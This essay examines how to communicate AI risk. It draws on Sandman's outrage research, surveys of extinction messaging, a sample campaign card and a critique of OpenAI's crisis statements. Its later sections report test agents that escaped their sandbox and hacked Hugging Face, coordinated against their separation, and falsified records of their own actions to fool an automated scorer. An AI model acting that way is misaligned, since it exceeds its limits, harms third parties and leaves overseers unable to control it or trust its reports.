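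Most of this research is better evidence about attitudes than about what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study fear made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. The Columbus risk film had a similar result among undecided homeowners.

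Some researchers would rather stress benefits. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the gains from preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the losses. The meta-analysis didn't quite test fear, because a loss message such as "you'll miss out on healthy gums" isn't frightening. The result is still a reason to try a version of an AI warning that describes what people would gain, such as independently checked medical tools.

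Whether a warning is proportionate is harder to judge for AI than for radon, because experts disagree so widely about the hazard. For possible disasters, Sandman recommends stressing how bad the outcome would be without implying that it is very likely, as insurance sellers do. He would describe the likeliest scenario and the worst one that isn't too unlikely to consider, and mention briefly that the danger may come to nothing. A few people will overreact for a while by checking the news constantly or taking precautions too soon. He calls this an adjustment reaction and thinks it is useful practice. Campaigners should help people through it instead of scolding them or retracting the warning.

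### Competing for attention

An apathetic audience gives a message little time. Sandman suggests planning for about 15 seconds, which is enough for one reason and one request, and keeping longer material ready for anyone who asks. He also advises showing some sympathy for the apathy, since the person giving the warning is asking people who already have plenty of worries to take on another.

A small request can come before most of the information. Sandman (2012) notes that people are more likely to read a leaflet after signing a petition than before. The leaflet is a nuisance before they sign, but afterwards it helps them explain to themselves why they signed. The first step has to be easy and worth doing, and people should know from the start that they can do more, or they may feel they have already done enough.

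Sandman would spend most of a campaign's effort on teachable moments and use the time between them to prepare. The discovery that Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems was such a moment. But according to Sandman, safety professionals tend to see a near miss as a warning, while almost everybody else takes it as evidence that the activity is fairly safe. A campaigner who tells people about the break-ins therefore has to explain what stopped them from being worse, and why the same thing might not stop them next time. Whether it is honest to use an incident this way depends on how well the incident represents the danger.

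Sandman claims that campaigns mostly move outrage from one risk to another, because he thinks the amount of fear and anger each person tends to feel hardly changes and is nearly all taken up by existing concerns. An AI campaigner who accepts this should ask what people will stop worrying about. People may have some outrage to spare just after a fight ends, so a town that has defeated one unpopular building may quickly start opposing the next. If he is right, residents who have just stopped a data centre might be unusually willing to hear about other dangers of AI.

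The evidence for this law is thin. Sandman's main example is that calls to pollution hotlines fell steeply after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He told some corporate clients that this was an ideal time to admit to pollution. But callers may have been just as worried about pollution and had less time to phone. He also heard that seat belt use dropped, but says he couldn't confirm it. An interview in Scientific American's *Outrage Fatigue Is Real. These Tips May Help* also calls moral outrage "a limited resource", but it is about exhaustion from being outraged all the time. Rankings such as Blue Rose's can't confirm the law either, because one issue can rise in a ranking only if another falls.

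Even a weak version of the claim that new worries displace old ones should make campaigners more careful. If the chance of extinction from AI is closer to 0.01 per cent than to 1 per cent, and worrying about it makes people less careful about wearing a seat belt, a successful campaign could leave its audience in more danger. Sandman uses the claim to reassure clients who are afraid of frightening people. He argues that they won't make anyone more fearful overall, so they may as well compete for a share of the worry people already have.

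### What one person can do about advanced AI

A homeowner can test for radon on her own, but she can't make an AI model safe. She can press for policy by contacting a legislator, voting or joining a group, but these will work only if many others do the same. Psychologists distinguish self-efficacy, the belief that you can carry out an action, from response efficacy, the belief that the action will work. Nearly anyone can email a legislator, so people mostly doubt whether it would achieve anything.

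Campaigners may want to suggest a more personal precaution, such as deleting a chatbot. Sandman says that even a symbolic precaution is better than none, but he has also warned that some precautions make people feel safer without making them much safer. Someone who believes that deleting an app protects her from extinction may never write to her senator. If a campaigner sees a boycott as a way to put pressure on a company, it is more honest to present it that way.

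The movement against nuclear weapons faced the same difficulty. Sandman and Valenti cite a 1983 study by Tyler and McGraw in which anti-nuclear activists thought nuclear war was more probable than other people did and worried about it more, but were also more likely to think that citizens could prevent it. Their hope may have come before their activism or after it. Sandman and Valenti think each leads to the other, which is a reason to get people doing something small early on.

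People can also lose hope. The campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons attracted millions of people in 1982, but by 1985 many of them no longer believed in it. Some found another approach and others gave up. Sandman and Valenti recommend short-term goals that people can reach and a believable picture of success. AI campaigners have described catastrophe in far more detail than they have described a world that handles advanced AI well. They can't simply borrow that picture from AI companies, because many of Blue Rose's respondents disliked the futures that the companies present as success.

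Anger may help people who feel powerless, because it directs their attention outwards. In Sandman's radon work, persuading parents to demand that a school test its classrooms made it easier to persuade them to test their own homes. The main precaution most people can take against advanced AI is to make demands of companies and governments. But Sandman and Valenti quote a Quaker lobbyist's warning that choosing an enemy soon leads people to dehumanise others. Campaigners can avoid some of that by criticising a specific decision, such as releasing a model without outside tests.

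People will more easily believe that an action could work if its target is smaller. A few dozen emails would go unnoticed in the debate over a national AI law, but a state senator whose committee is about to vote might notice them. The campaigner can call the senator's office first to ask how it records messages from constituents. If the staff say they ignore form letters, the campaigner should ask people to do something else.

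### A warning for electricians

Suppose a state senate is considering a bill that would require an independent safety test before a company releases its most powerful AI models. A campaigner wants 200 of the 2,000 members of an electricians' association to email their senators before a committee votes in three weeks. Conversations with a dozen members suggest that most have heard of the danger and think it might be real, but haven't given it much thought. Several like using a chatbot to write quotes. Some earn good money wiring data centres and worry that anyone who warns about AI wants to shut the centres down.

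A retired electrical inspector who belongs to the association agrees to speak for a minute at the monthly meeting, and puts a card on each table. The front of the card reads:

> An inspector checks your wiring before the walls close up. No law in this state requires AI companies to have their most powerful systems inspected. Email your senator by Tuesday and ask for a yes vote on outside testing.

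On the back is more detail for anyone who turns it over:

> This year, AI models made by Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had given them internet access. Outside reviewers thought the company's models probably weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but weren't confident that its checks would have revealed a bigger danger. Nobody can measure the long-term risk. Half the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey put the chance of human extinction or something as bad at 5 per cent or more. Other experts think that is far too high. The bill doesn't stop data centre construction or ban the AI tools you use now. If you have two minutes, you can scan the code and email your senator. One email may not change a vote, but a lot of them from one trade are harder to ignore. If you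 have an hour, you can come with us to the capitol on Monday. If you're not convinced, you can ask me about it at the break.

The front takes about 15 seconds to read. It appeals to a rule electricians already live with, that nobody gets to sign off his own dangerous work, and the inspector is a natural person to make that appeal. The back raises fear by describing a real incident, with the uncertainty stated next to it. The sentence about data centres addresses the most likely objection to the remedy. The card combines the risk with an easy action because members will be at different stages, and in Columbus the two films together worked best on undecided people. It also offers a choice of actions, which Sandman thinks makes people more committed to whatever they pick. Members who send an email should later hear how the committee voted.

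The comparison with wiring is imperfect because electrical inspectors work from rules based on long experience of fires and shocks, while nobody yet knows how to test an AI model for every serious danger. The speaker should admit this if a member raises it. Some electricians may also dislike inspectors and be annoyed by the opening line. The campaigner can find out by showing the card to a few members before she prints it.

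A worse card for the same meeting might read:

> AI will kill everyone you love by 2030. Even the people building it admit it. Once it's smarter than us, no law on Earth will stop it. Every data centre you wire brings that day closer. Wake up and share this with everyone you know!

In the first sentence, the writer presents a disputed possibility as a forecast with a date, and in the second, falsely claims that AI developers agree with it. If no law can stop AI, readers have no reason to email a senator about one. In the line about data centres, the writer blames readers for earning a living, which gives them good reason to dismiss the whole card as nonsense. Readers who are already frightened become more frightened and get nothing useful to do, since sharing the card only raises awareness. Committed activists might still love it, as many loved the bombing runs, and their praise could convince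 the writer that it works on electricians.

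## Testing what AI warnings do to an audience

The campaigner can test her card on a few electricians before the meeting. She can ask which of two cards they prefer, whether one worried them, or whether it made them want a law, but she can't tell from their answers how many members will email a senator. Researchers who test AI warnings have mostly asked about preferences and beliefs, and have less often counted what people did afterwards.

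### Which message people pick

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages. People picked the most and least compelling of the four, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

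This is maxdiff, the method Blue Rose Research uses to rank political issues. Each person saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, so each of the 18 messages appeared about three times per person and about 3,500 times in the survey. Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last among most groups of Americans, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

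The scores only compare the 18 messages with each other, so they don't measure how strongly any message affected people. The researchers didn't ask what people believed before and after reading, so the test can't show that any message changed a belief.

The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* gives an example from the researcher Ganga Shreedhar. People told her team that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but when the team tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better.

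Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message can also lower the average for a whole theme. The mental health average fell sharply because of a single message, in which someone says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real. People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. The low score for existential risk also rests on only three messages, and a better one might score higher.

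Audiences may also respond better to a warning about extinction when it comes at the end of a story than when it stands alone. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. One story appealed to men and women on both the left and the right. It began with current problems such as jobs and data centres, moved on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. The dial records only immediate reactions, so it can't show whether people will remember the story a week later.

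### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings fail partly because people avoid thinking about death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. If that is right, a louder warning about extinction would make matters worse, as it does for people in denial. The researchers admit they are inferring this from work on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence on AI warnings.

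Their own results don't fit the explanation very well. Weapons of mass destruction kill people too, but messages about them did better than those about inequality or mental health. Messages about children did better still, although people in the focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. Perhaps another family's tragedy doesn't remind people of their own death as extinction does. The researchers also argue that nuclear war felt real to audiences in the 1980s because of Hiroshima and the Second World War. By that argument, a warning's effect depends on whether people can connect the danger to something they know, and may have little to do with death.

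They list that as a separate barrier, along with people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. People may also simply not believe AI will kill everyone.

A researcher could test whether death or remoteness puts people off by comparing two new messages. One would describe a future in which AI makes all the important decisions and nobody dies. The other would describe a faulty AI system that kills patients at the local hospital. The hospital message should do worse if death puts people off, and the message about the future should do worse if remoteness does.

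### Whether a warning changes beliefs

Researchers can test whether a warning changes minds by asking the same people the same questions before and after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports such a test, held at a talk at Harvard in March. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

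The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. When the researchers used the midpoint of each range, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median answer moved further, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent, because a few people near the middle changing their answers can push it into the next range.

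It is hard to say what caused even this smaller rise, because there was no control group. Soares and Kestin acknowledge that people who had just listened to him for an hour may have felt they ought to agree with him. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Before it began, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters shown the same statement in a 2023 poll. The result is therefore weak evidence of how such a talk would affect electricians at a monthly meeting.

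Newcomers seemed to change their minds most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. But Kestin and Soares didn't ask how much people had known until after the talk, and someone whose mind had just changed might well decide that they hadn't known much.

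The survey also can't show whether the talk made anyone's estimate more accurate. On a similar question in 2023, the median AI researcher said 5 per cent. The Harvard audience started about ten times higher and moved further from that figure after the talk. The researchers may be wrong, though, and their question didn't assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. People at the talk also became more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that the audience had really updated their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker who was mistaken could have had the same effect.

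Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk and then asked how it had affected them. He did not survey them beforehand. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned, but 20 of the readers were his friends and family, and readers could easily have guessed which answer he hoped for. The differences between the results for the four texts were small enough to be due to chance.

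In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly examined whether describing AI in human terms affects what people think of it. They gave 718 people articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions used phrases such as "how they think", while others referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to most answers.

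Another 97 people read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday", with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms. Afterward, they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the answers are if views changed than if they didn't, was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. It doesn't measure how large the changes were. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's fear of losing control of AI.

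The change in views about society is more reliable than the change in views about safety testing, because people answered the same question about society before and after reading. For safety testing, the researchers asked different questions each time, always in the same order, so the questions may have caused part of the change. They also compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, although the 718 other readers could have shown how much people's answers change after reading any articles about AI. The readers were also unusually patient, since each got $16.50 for a session that took 38 minutes on average and had to pass a comprehension test, whereas Sandman plans for about 15 seconds of attention.

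If the loss of confidence in testing is real, it is a problem for campaigns like the one aimed at electricians, whose card asks for outside tests of powerful models. A more frightening card might persuade electricians that AI is dangerous and also that the tests won't work. Research on fear appeals suggests that people become defensive when they believe both.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

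Some critics worry instead that extinction warnings will succeed and draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with an opening line, about either existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines.

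Existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms didn't consistently fall. People in the third experiment rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, so disbelief may explain the low score in the maxdiff test.

One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The larger third experiment showed no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four (69 × 0.05) would be expected to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. When they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

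These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people think present harms matter less. They are weaker evidence about attention, because people can rate every danger as serious but have limited time. Someone might be as worried about biased hiring software as before and still go to a meeting about extinction instead of one about hiring software. Sandman's claim that new worries displace old ones is partly about this competition for attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments don't show whether extinction stories affect what institutions fund and what regulators look at.

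### From concern to action

A forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports a randomised trial from March 2026 that came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

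Extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act on it, since the scale appears to give the top theme 100 and rate the others against it. The petition figure covers everybody, so it can't show which harm got people to sign. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group planned to test how different harms affected petition signing and joining a campaign. Signature counts for each harm would be better evidence than the index.

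The post also compares about 300 people at a London protest against extinction risk with more than 1,800 signatures on a Pennsylvania petition that stopped a data centre. The difference might have little to do with the message, because signing a petition takes a minute while going to a protest takes much of a day, and the petitioners were trying to stop only one building.

The table compares what the AI studies found about warnings of extinction or catastrophe on four kinds of measure.

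| Measure | Findings |
|---|---|
| Concern and belief | Rose a little after headlines and after the Harvard talk; views of AI's effect on society worsened after the Doomsday packet |
| Policy support | Strong agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent at Harvard; about four in five of Wilson's readers said they had become more supportive of regulation |
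| Intended action | Extinction came last in both the American maxdiff test and the British trial |
| Real action | More than a quarter signed the British petition, but that figure combines all the harms |

Extinction warnings seem to change beliefs but come last when people say what would make them act. Both findings can be true because Hoes and Gilardi compared warnings with no warning, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared warnings with each other. A reader who finds a message about jobs more compelling than an extinction warning may still be more worried about extinction than if she had read neither.

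Jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. These rankings don't contradict each other, because the Americans had no environmental message to choose. The countries and questions also differed. Worry about jobs may not lead to political action. In the American focus groups, people cared a lot about work but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

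Concern can also rise without leading to action. In a climate experiment, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report or an AI-written letter from the future, in some cases written as if by their own child. The letters made parents feel more for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations. Measuring only feelings would have made the letters look effective.

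### A test that would detect miscalibration

A warning can raise concern by informing people or merely by scaring them, and the average rise in concern doesn't show which happened. An accurate warning should reduce some people's fear. Someone who thinks AI is almost certain to destroy humanity has some reason to become less certain when she learns that most AI researchers put the chance far lower. Testing whether a warning improves calibration therefore requires knowing how likely each person thought the danger was beforehand.

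Participants would first estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next ten years, as a number out of 10,000. The scale must be this fine because the lowest range offered at Harvard, "under 5 per cent", covers both 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. They would then say how bad things would be if people lost control of AI, and separately how worried, angry and helpless they feel.

Earlier studies have asked about probability and severity separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports a survey in which 120 AI experts and 400 American voters judged both the likelihood and the impact of 18 risks. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts divided their probabilities among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A researcher could ask the public the same questions and compare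 their answers with the experts', though agreement wouldn't prove the public right.

Next, the researcher would randomly give each person one of three texts. The first is a neutral article about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a similar baseline in its experiment, a magazine story that didn't mention existential risk. The other two texts are the same warning, except that one quotes an expert who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 and the other quotes an expert who puts it at 1 in 100. Both experts should be real people who hold those views, and every participant should see the full range of estimates before the study ends.

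Afterwards, people answer the opening questions again. Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Median estimate of extinction, out of 10,000 | Average worry, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral article | 100 | 4.0 |
| Warning that quotes 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 6.5 |
| Warning that quotes 1 in 100 | 500 | 6.6 |

People who read in this warning that the chance was 1 in 10,000 gave an estimate 500 times as high, which was also five times the estimate of people who read no warning. Something else in the text, perhaps a vivid description of the end of the world, influenced them more than the number did. With a better warning, people who read the lower figure would give lower estimates and worry less than those who read the higher one, though not in proportion.

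The researcher should also ask readers what number the text gave. A reader who can't remember needs a clearer text. One who remembers the number but doesn't believe it may have good reasons, especially if she has read other experts. If a reader accepts 1 in 10,000 but is as worried as people who accept 1 in 100, she may be neglecting probability, and the simplest way to find out is to ask her why she is that worried.

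The study should also include people who are already alarmed, because the same warning may affect them differently. The researcher can identify them from their answers to the opening questions, then randomise them separately. Any warning they see should be one that a campaign would really use. The researcher should tell them the subject beforehand, let them stop at any time and make support available.

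The study would have to be fairly large. In Sandman's solvent-spill experiment, outrage changed perceived risk by about a quarter of a standard deviation. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that size between two groups, each needs about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.25² ≈ 250 people

Testing three texts on two kinds of reader, calm and alarmed, takes six groups. If a third of the readers drop out, the researcher has to recruit 375 for each group, or 2,250 in all. Wilson paid about $1.57 for each reader he recruited online, so the first round might cost around $3,500, plus the extra cost of finding enough alarmed readers.

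Measuring real action takes more people. The researcher could offer everyone a link for emailing their legislator and count the emails. If 25 per cent sent one after the neutral article and 30 per cent after a warning, she would need about 1,250 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A campaigner who can't afford that can still learn from a smaller test whether her text gives people a wildly wrong idea of the risk.

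Six weeks later, everyone would answer the questions again without rereading the text. By then, some people may have joined a group or written to a senator even though their worry has faded, while others may still be worried and losing sleep but have taken no action. The people the warning upset most may not come back, so the researcher should check how frightened the dropouts were just after reading it.

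## Communicating with people who are already upset

A successful warning leaves some people upset, and many people are upset about AI before a campaigner says anything to them. Sandman recommends outrage management, which aims to calm people, for small hazards and crisis communication for serious ones. In a crisis, he tells officials to help people bear their fear and act sensibly, rather than try to eliminate the fear.

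### When the two sides disagree about the hazard

With AI, people often disagree about the hazard, so they also disagree about which of the two approaches the situation calls for. An AI company benefits if people calm down, so its own estimate of the hazard can't settle the disagreement.

Much of the advice applies whether the hazard is large or small, so a speaker can admit mistakes, take people's feelings seriously and acknowledge what isn't known before anyone has settled its size. The size matters most when deciding whether to reassure people. Calming people about a danger that turns out to be real leaves them unprotected, while treating a small danger as a crisis leads to some lost sleep and needless precautions. That is a reason to follow Sandman's advice to err on the alarming side in a crisis. But he wrote it for officials, who tend to reassure. A campaigner is probably erring on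 the alarming side already, and needless precautions can be expensive if they include stopping a useful technology.

It also helps to notice whether people are angry or frightened. Someone who is angry at the speaker mostly wants to be heard, while someone who is frightened wants to know what to do. After an accident, a company may meet both in the same room.

### A data centre next door

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre on the edge of a small town. Independent measurements at its other sites suggest that the noise and pollution will be slight, but most Americans oppose having a data centre nearby, and 300 residents come to the first meeting angry. The company may want to advertise the jobs it will bring. In AIHA's *Three Ways to Manage Controversies* (2016), Sandman classes that as public relations, which tries to turn uninterested people into weak supporters, whereas outrage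 management tries to make strong opponents weaker and less passionate. Advertising the jobs might work on people who stayed at home, but it offers the angry residents nothing they asked for.

Sandman recommends six strategies for dealing with people who are already upset, and the first is to take a middle position. In *Reducing Outrage* (1998), he argues that a company claiming to be "perfectly safe" will lose a public fight to critics who call it "terribly dangerous", but that a company admitting to being "modestly dangerous" has a chance. If a company deserves a B-minus, activists can get away with giving it an F, but it can't get away with giving itself an A. So the manager at the meeting shouldn't promise that nobody will notice the building. She can say that people in the nearest twelve houses will hear the fans on still nights, and that the building won't affect their wells.

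Next she admits what the company did wrong. Perhaps it hid its identity by buying the land through a firm with another name. She should raise this herself, apologise, and do both again at the next meeting, because Sandman thinks the people a company has wronged decide when it can move on. She should be as open about current problems. If a backup generator at another site failed an emissions test last month, she should tell residents herself, because he thinks omissions and spin damage credibility nearly as much as lies do.

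Suppose the company then agrees to move the fans to the far side of the building. Sandman's advice, listed in PR News' *Creating Calm Amid a Storm*, is to credit the critics who pushed for the change, though the company will be tempted to present it as its own idea. Crediting the critics is usually accurate, and it lets residents leave having won something.

Sharing control costs the company more. Residents could choose an acoustic engineer at the company's expense, and a contract could require the company to shut down part of the building whenever the noise passes an agreed limit. Where a company can't share control, Sandman recommends accountability instead. Here that could mean publishing every meter reading and paying a penalty for each breach.

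The last strategy is to raise concerns that people haven't voiced. A resident may talk about water because planning boards take water seriously, when his real worry is that his house will lose value or that the computers inside might take over his daughter's job. Sandman warns against telling people how they feel, so the manager could mention that some people in other towns worried about house prices, then wait to see whether anyone responds.

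Sometimes the critics are right. The measurements might show that the fans will keep the nearest families awake, and the town might get very few jobs. The company should then fix what it can. If it still plans to build, Sandman advises it to admit that its opponents are right to oppose it and to be candid about who holds the power. The manager might say, "You'd be better off without us. The county board votes in March and we expect to win. Here is how to object, and here is what we'd pay each household." He expects opponents to stay opposed but become calmer, more willing to negotiate, and more realistic if they lose. Residents may reasonably prefer to stay angry until March if anger will bring more people to the hearing.

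These strategies may reduce anger more than fear. In the first of the New Jersey experiments, an official's openness affected readers' anger far more than their view of the risk. The company might regain some goodwill without persuading many people that the building is safe.

### OpenAI's statements after the July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and meant to keep the models off the internet. But AI agents running on the models got out and, over several days, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done it.

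Sandman separates crises that endanger the public from crises of reputation, which feel like crises mainly to the company. The Hugging Face hack was both kinds. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports experts' estimates that OpenAI's investigation had used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing power. OpenAI also called the incident unprecedented and expected others like it. People had reason to be frightened, so Sandman's crisis advice is a fair standard for judging what the company told them.

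Sandman tells officials not to over-reassure, and OpenAI avoided the crudest way of doing so by describing an "unprecedented cyber incident". Accurate statements that leave a false impression are harder to avoid. In *Dilemmas in Emergency Communication Policy*, Sandman (2003) recalls that during the Three Mile Island accident the utility announced that the plant was "cooling according to design". Its public relations director later explained that engineers design such plants to cool even when people make serious mistakes. Sandman thinks the announcement irreparably damaged the utility's credibility.

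Two of OpenAI's early sentences resemble it. On 21 July the company wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, dates that discovery to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement and about six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The July statement credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems but left out when OpenAI noticed.

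The other sentence came on 28 July, when OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. But Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that on 19 July another internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had created an administrator credential for itself inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI may not have known this by 28 July. Even so, anyone who took the sentence to mean that only an abandoned prototype was a problem would have been too reassured.

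OpenAI did better at admitting uncertainty. It called its first findings preliminary. When reporters asked Sam Altman, its chief executive, whether the agents might have hacked more systems, he answered, "There could be, yeah." Greg Brockman, the company's president, had avoided journalists' questions a few days earlier because the investigation wasn't finished, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Sandman rejects the common advice not to speculate in a crisis, since people who get no answer will go to somebody who knows less. He wants speakers to rank the possibilities, explain what they have ruled out, and describe the worst case they are still considering. OpenAI might have said:

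> We think the agents were trying to cheat on a test. We don't know yet how many took part, how long this had been going on, or whether they reached other companies. The worst possibility we're checking is that they still have access somewhere. We'll report again on Friday even if we have nothing new.

Sharing a dilemma means letting people see a hard choice before it is resolved. OpenAI faced a dilemma in testing models with their safeguards reduced, which helps it find out how dangerous the models could be but makes the test itself more dangerous. In July the company explained why it ran the test this way and admitted that tighter controls would slow its research. It didn't ask whether such tests should continue or who else should have a say.

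The July statement shows little empathy and contains no apology. In it, OpenAI thanked Hugging Face and quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanking OpenAI. Delangue sounded less content when he told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents "sounds like 101". Hugging Face was the victim, yet its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told users it was sorry for any disruption. At a security conference in August, two OpenAI employees repeated that the AI had acted in a way the company "did not intend". Many people praised their candour, but somebody whose data the agents had reached might hear an excuse. OpenAI may have had legal reasons to be careful, and Sandman describes lawyers and outrage managers as natural antagonists. But OpenAI could have said it was sorry for the trouble without conceding that it broke the law.

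Hugging Face also gave people something to do by telling users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for odd activity. OpenAI encouraged security professionals to apply for access to its models and use them for defence. That may be sound advice, but following it means using OpenAI's products, and OpenAI gave everybody else nothing to do.

By 26 August, OpenAI was calling the break-in a "warning shot". It admitted that an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet in late May, and that the people handling a security incident in early July hadn't grasped what was happening. Axios reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alarm on 27 June, and that staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. This is a real admission of past mistakes, but "hindsight"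 understates how much the company's own staff had noticed at the time.

### What investigators and California added

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a separate account on the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked, and joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, apparently to fool an automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI's August account describes much of the same cooperation,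 but in July the company had described models "hyperfocused" on solving a test, and anyone who had read only that statement would have pictured a simpler problem.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls dangerous, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The table compares the three accounts, using the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

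| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | California Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack? | To cheat on a test | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight |
| How did OpenAI find out? | Its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July | Outside the investigation | Hugging Face told it, days later |
| Could OpenAI have acted sooner? | Yes, with hindsight | Outside the investigation | Yes, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" |
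| Was it part of a pattern? | In July: a few other cases, none as severe | Outside the investigation | Yes, OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

The complaint contains allegations, and its writers want to win a case. They say OpenAI admitted to the 80 incidents, but they don't say how serious most of them were. They also use "loss of control" more loosely than people who warn of catastrophe, since OpenAI was able to stop the agents in July. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the reports it had published. Bonta's lawyers object to talk of "rogue" AI because it draws attention away from what the company chose to do, a reason Sandman would recognise.

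### Calming people about a real danger

Everything the manager did at the data centre meeting would calm the residents just as well if the measurements were false. After she apologised, credited them and asked about their worries, they could go home content to live beside a generator that was making them ill. She needn't be lying, because her employer may have told her the hazard was small. Sandman's model doesn't estimate the hazard, so applying it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

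An outsider can start by asking what control the company has given up. A textbook page from BCcampus, a Canadian educational organisation, states the principle as "You cannot disempower people and reassure them at the same time." This works better as a test than as a prediction, because a charming manager can reassure people who have no power. Residents have a share of control if they can choose what to measure, publish a bad result and have the fans switched off, but they have none if they can only describe their feelings to a sympathetic listener.

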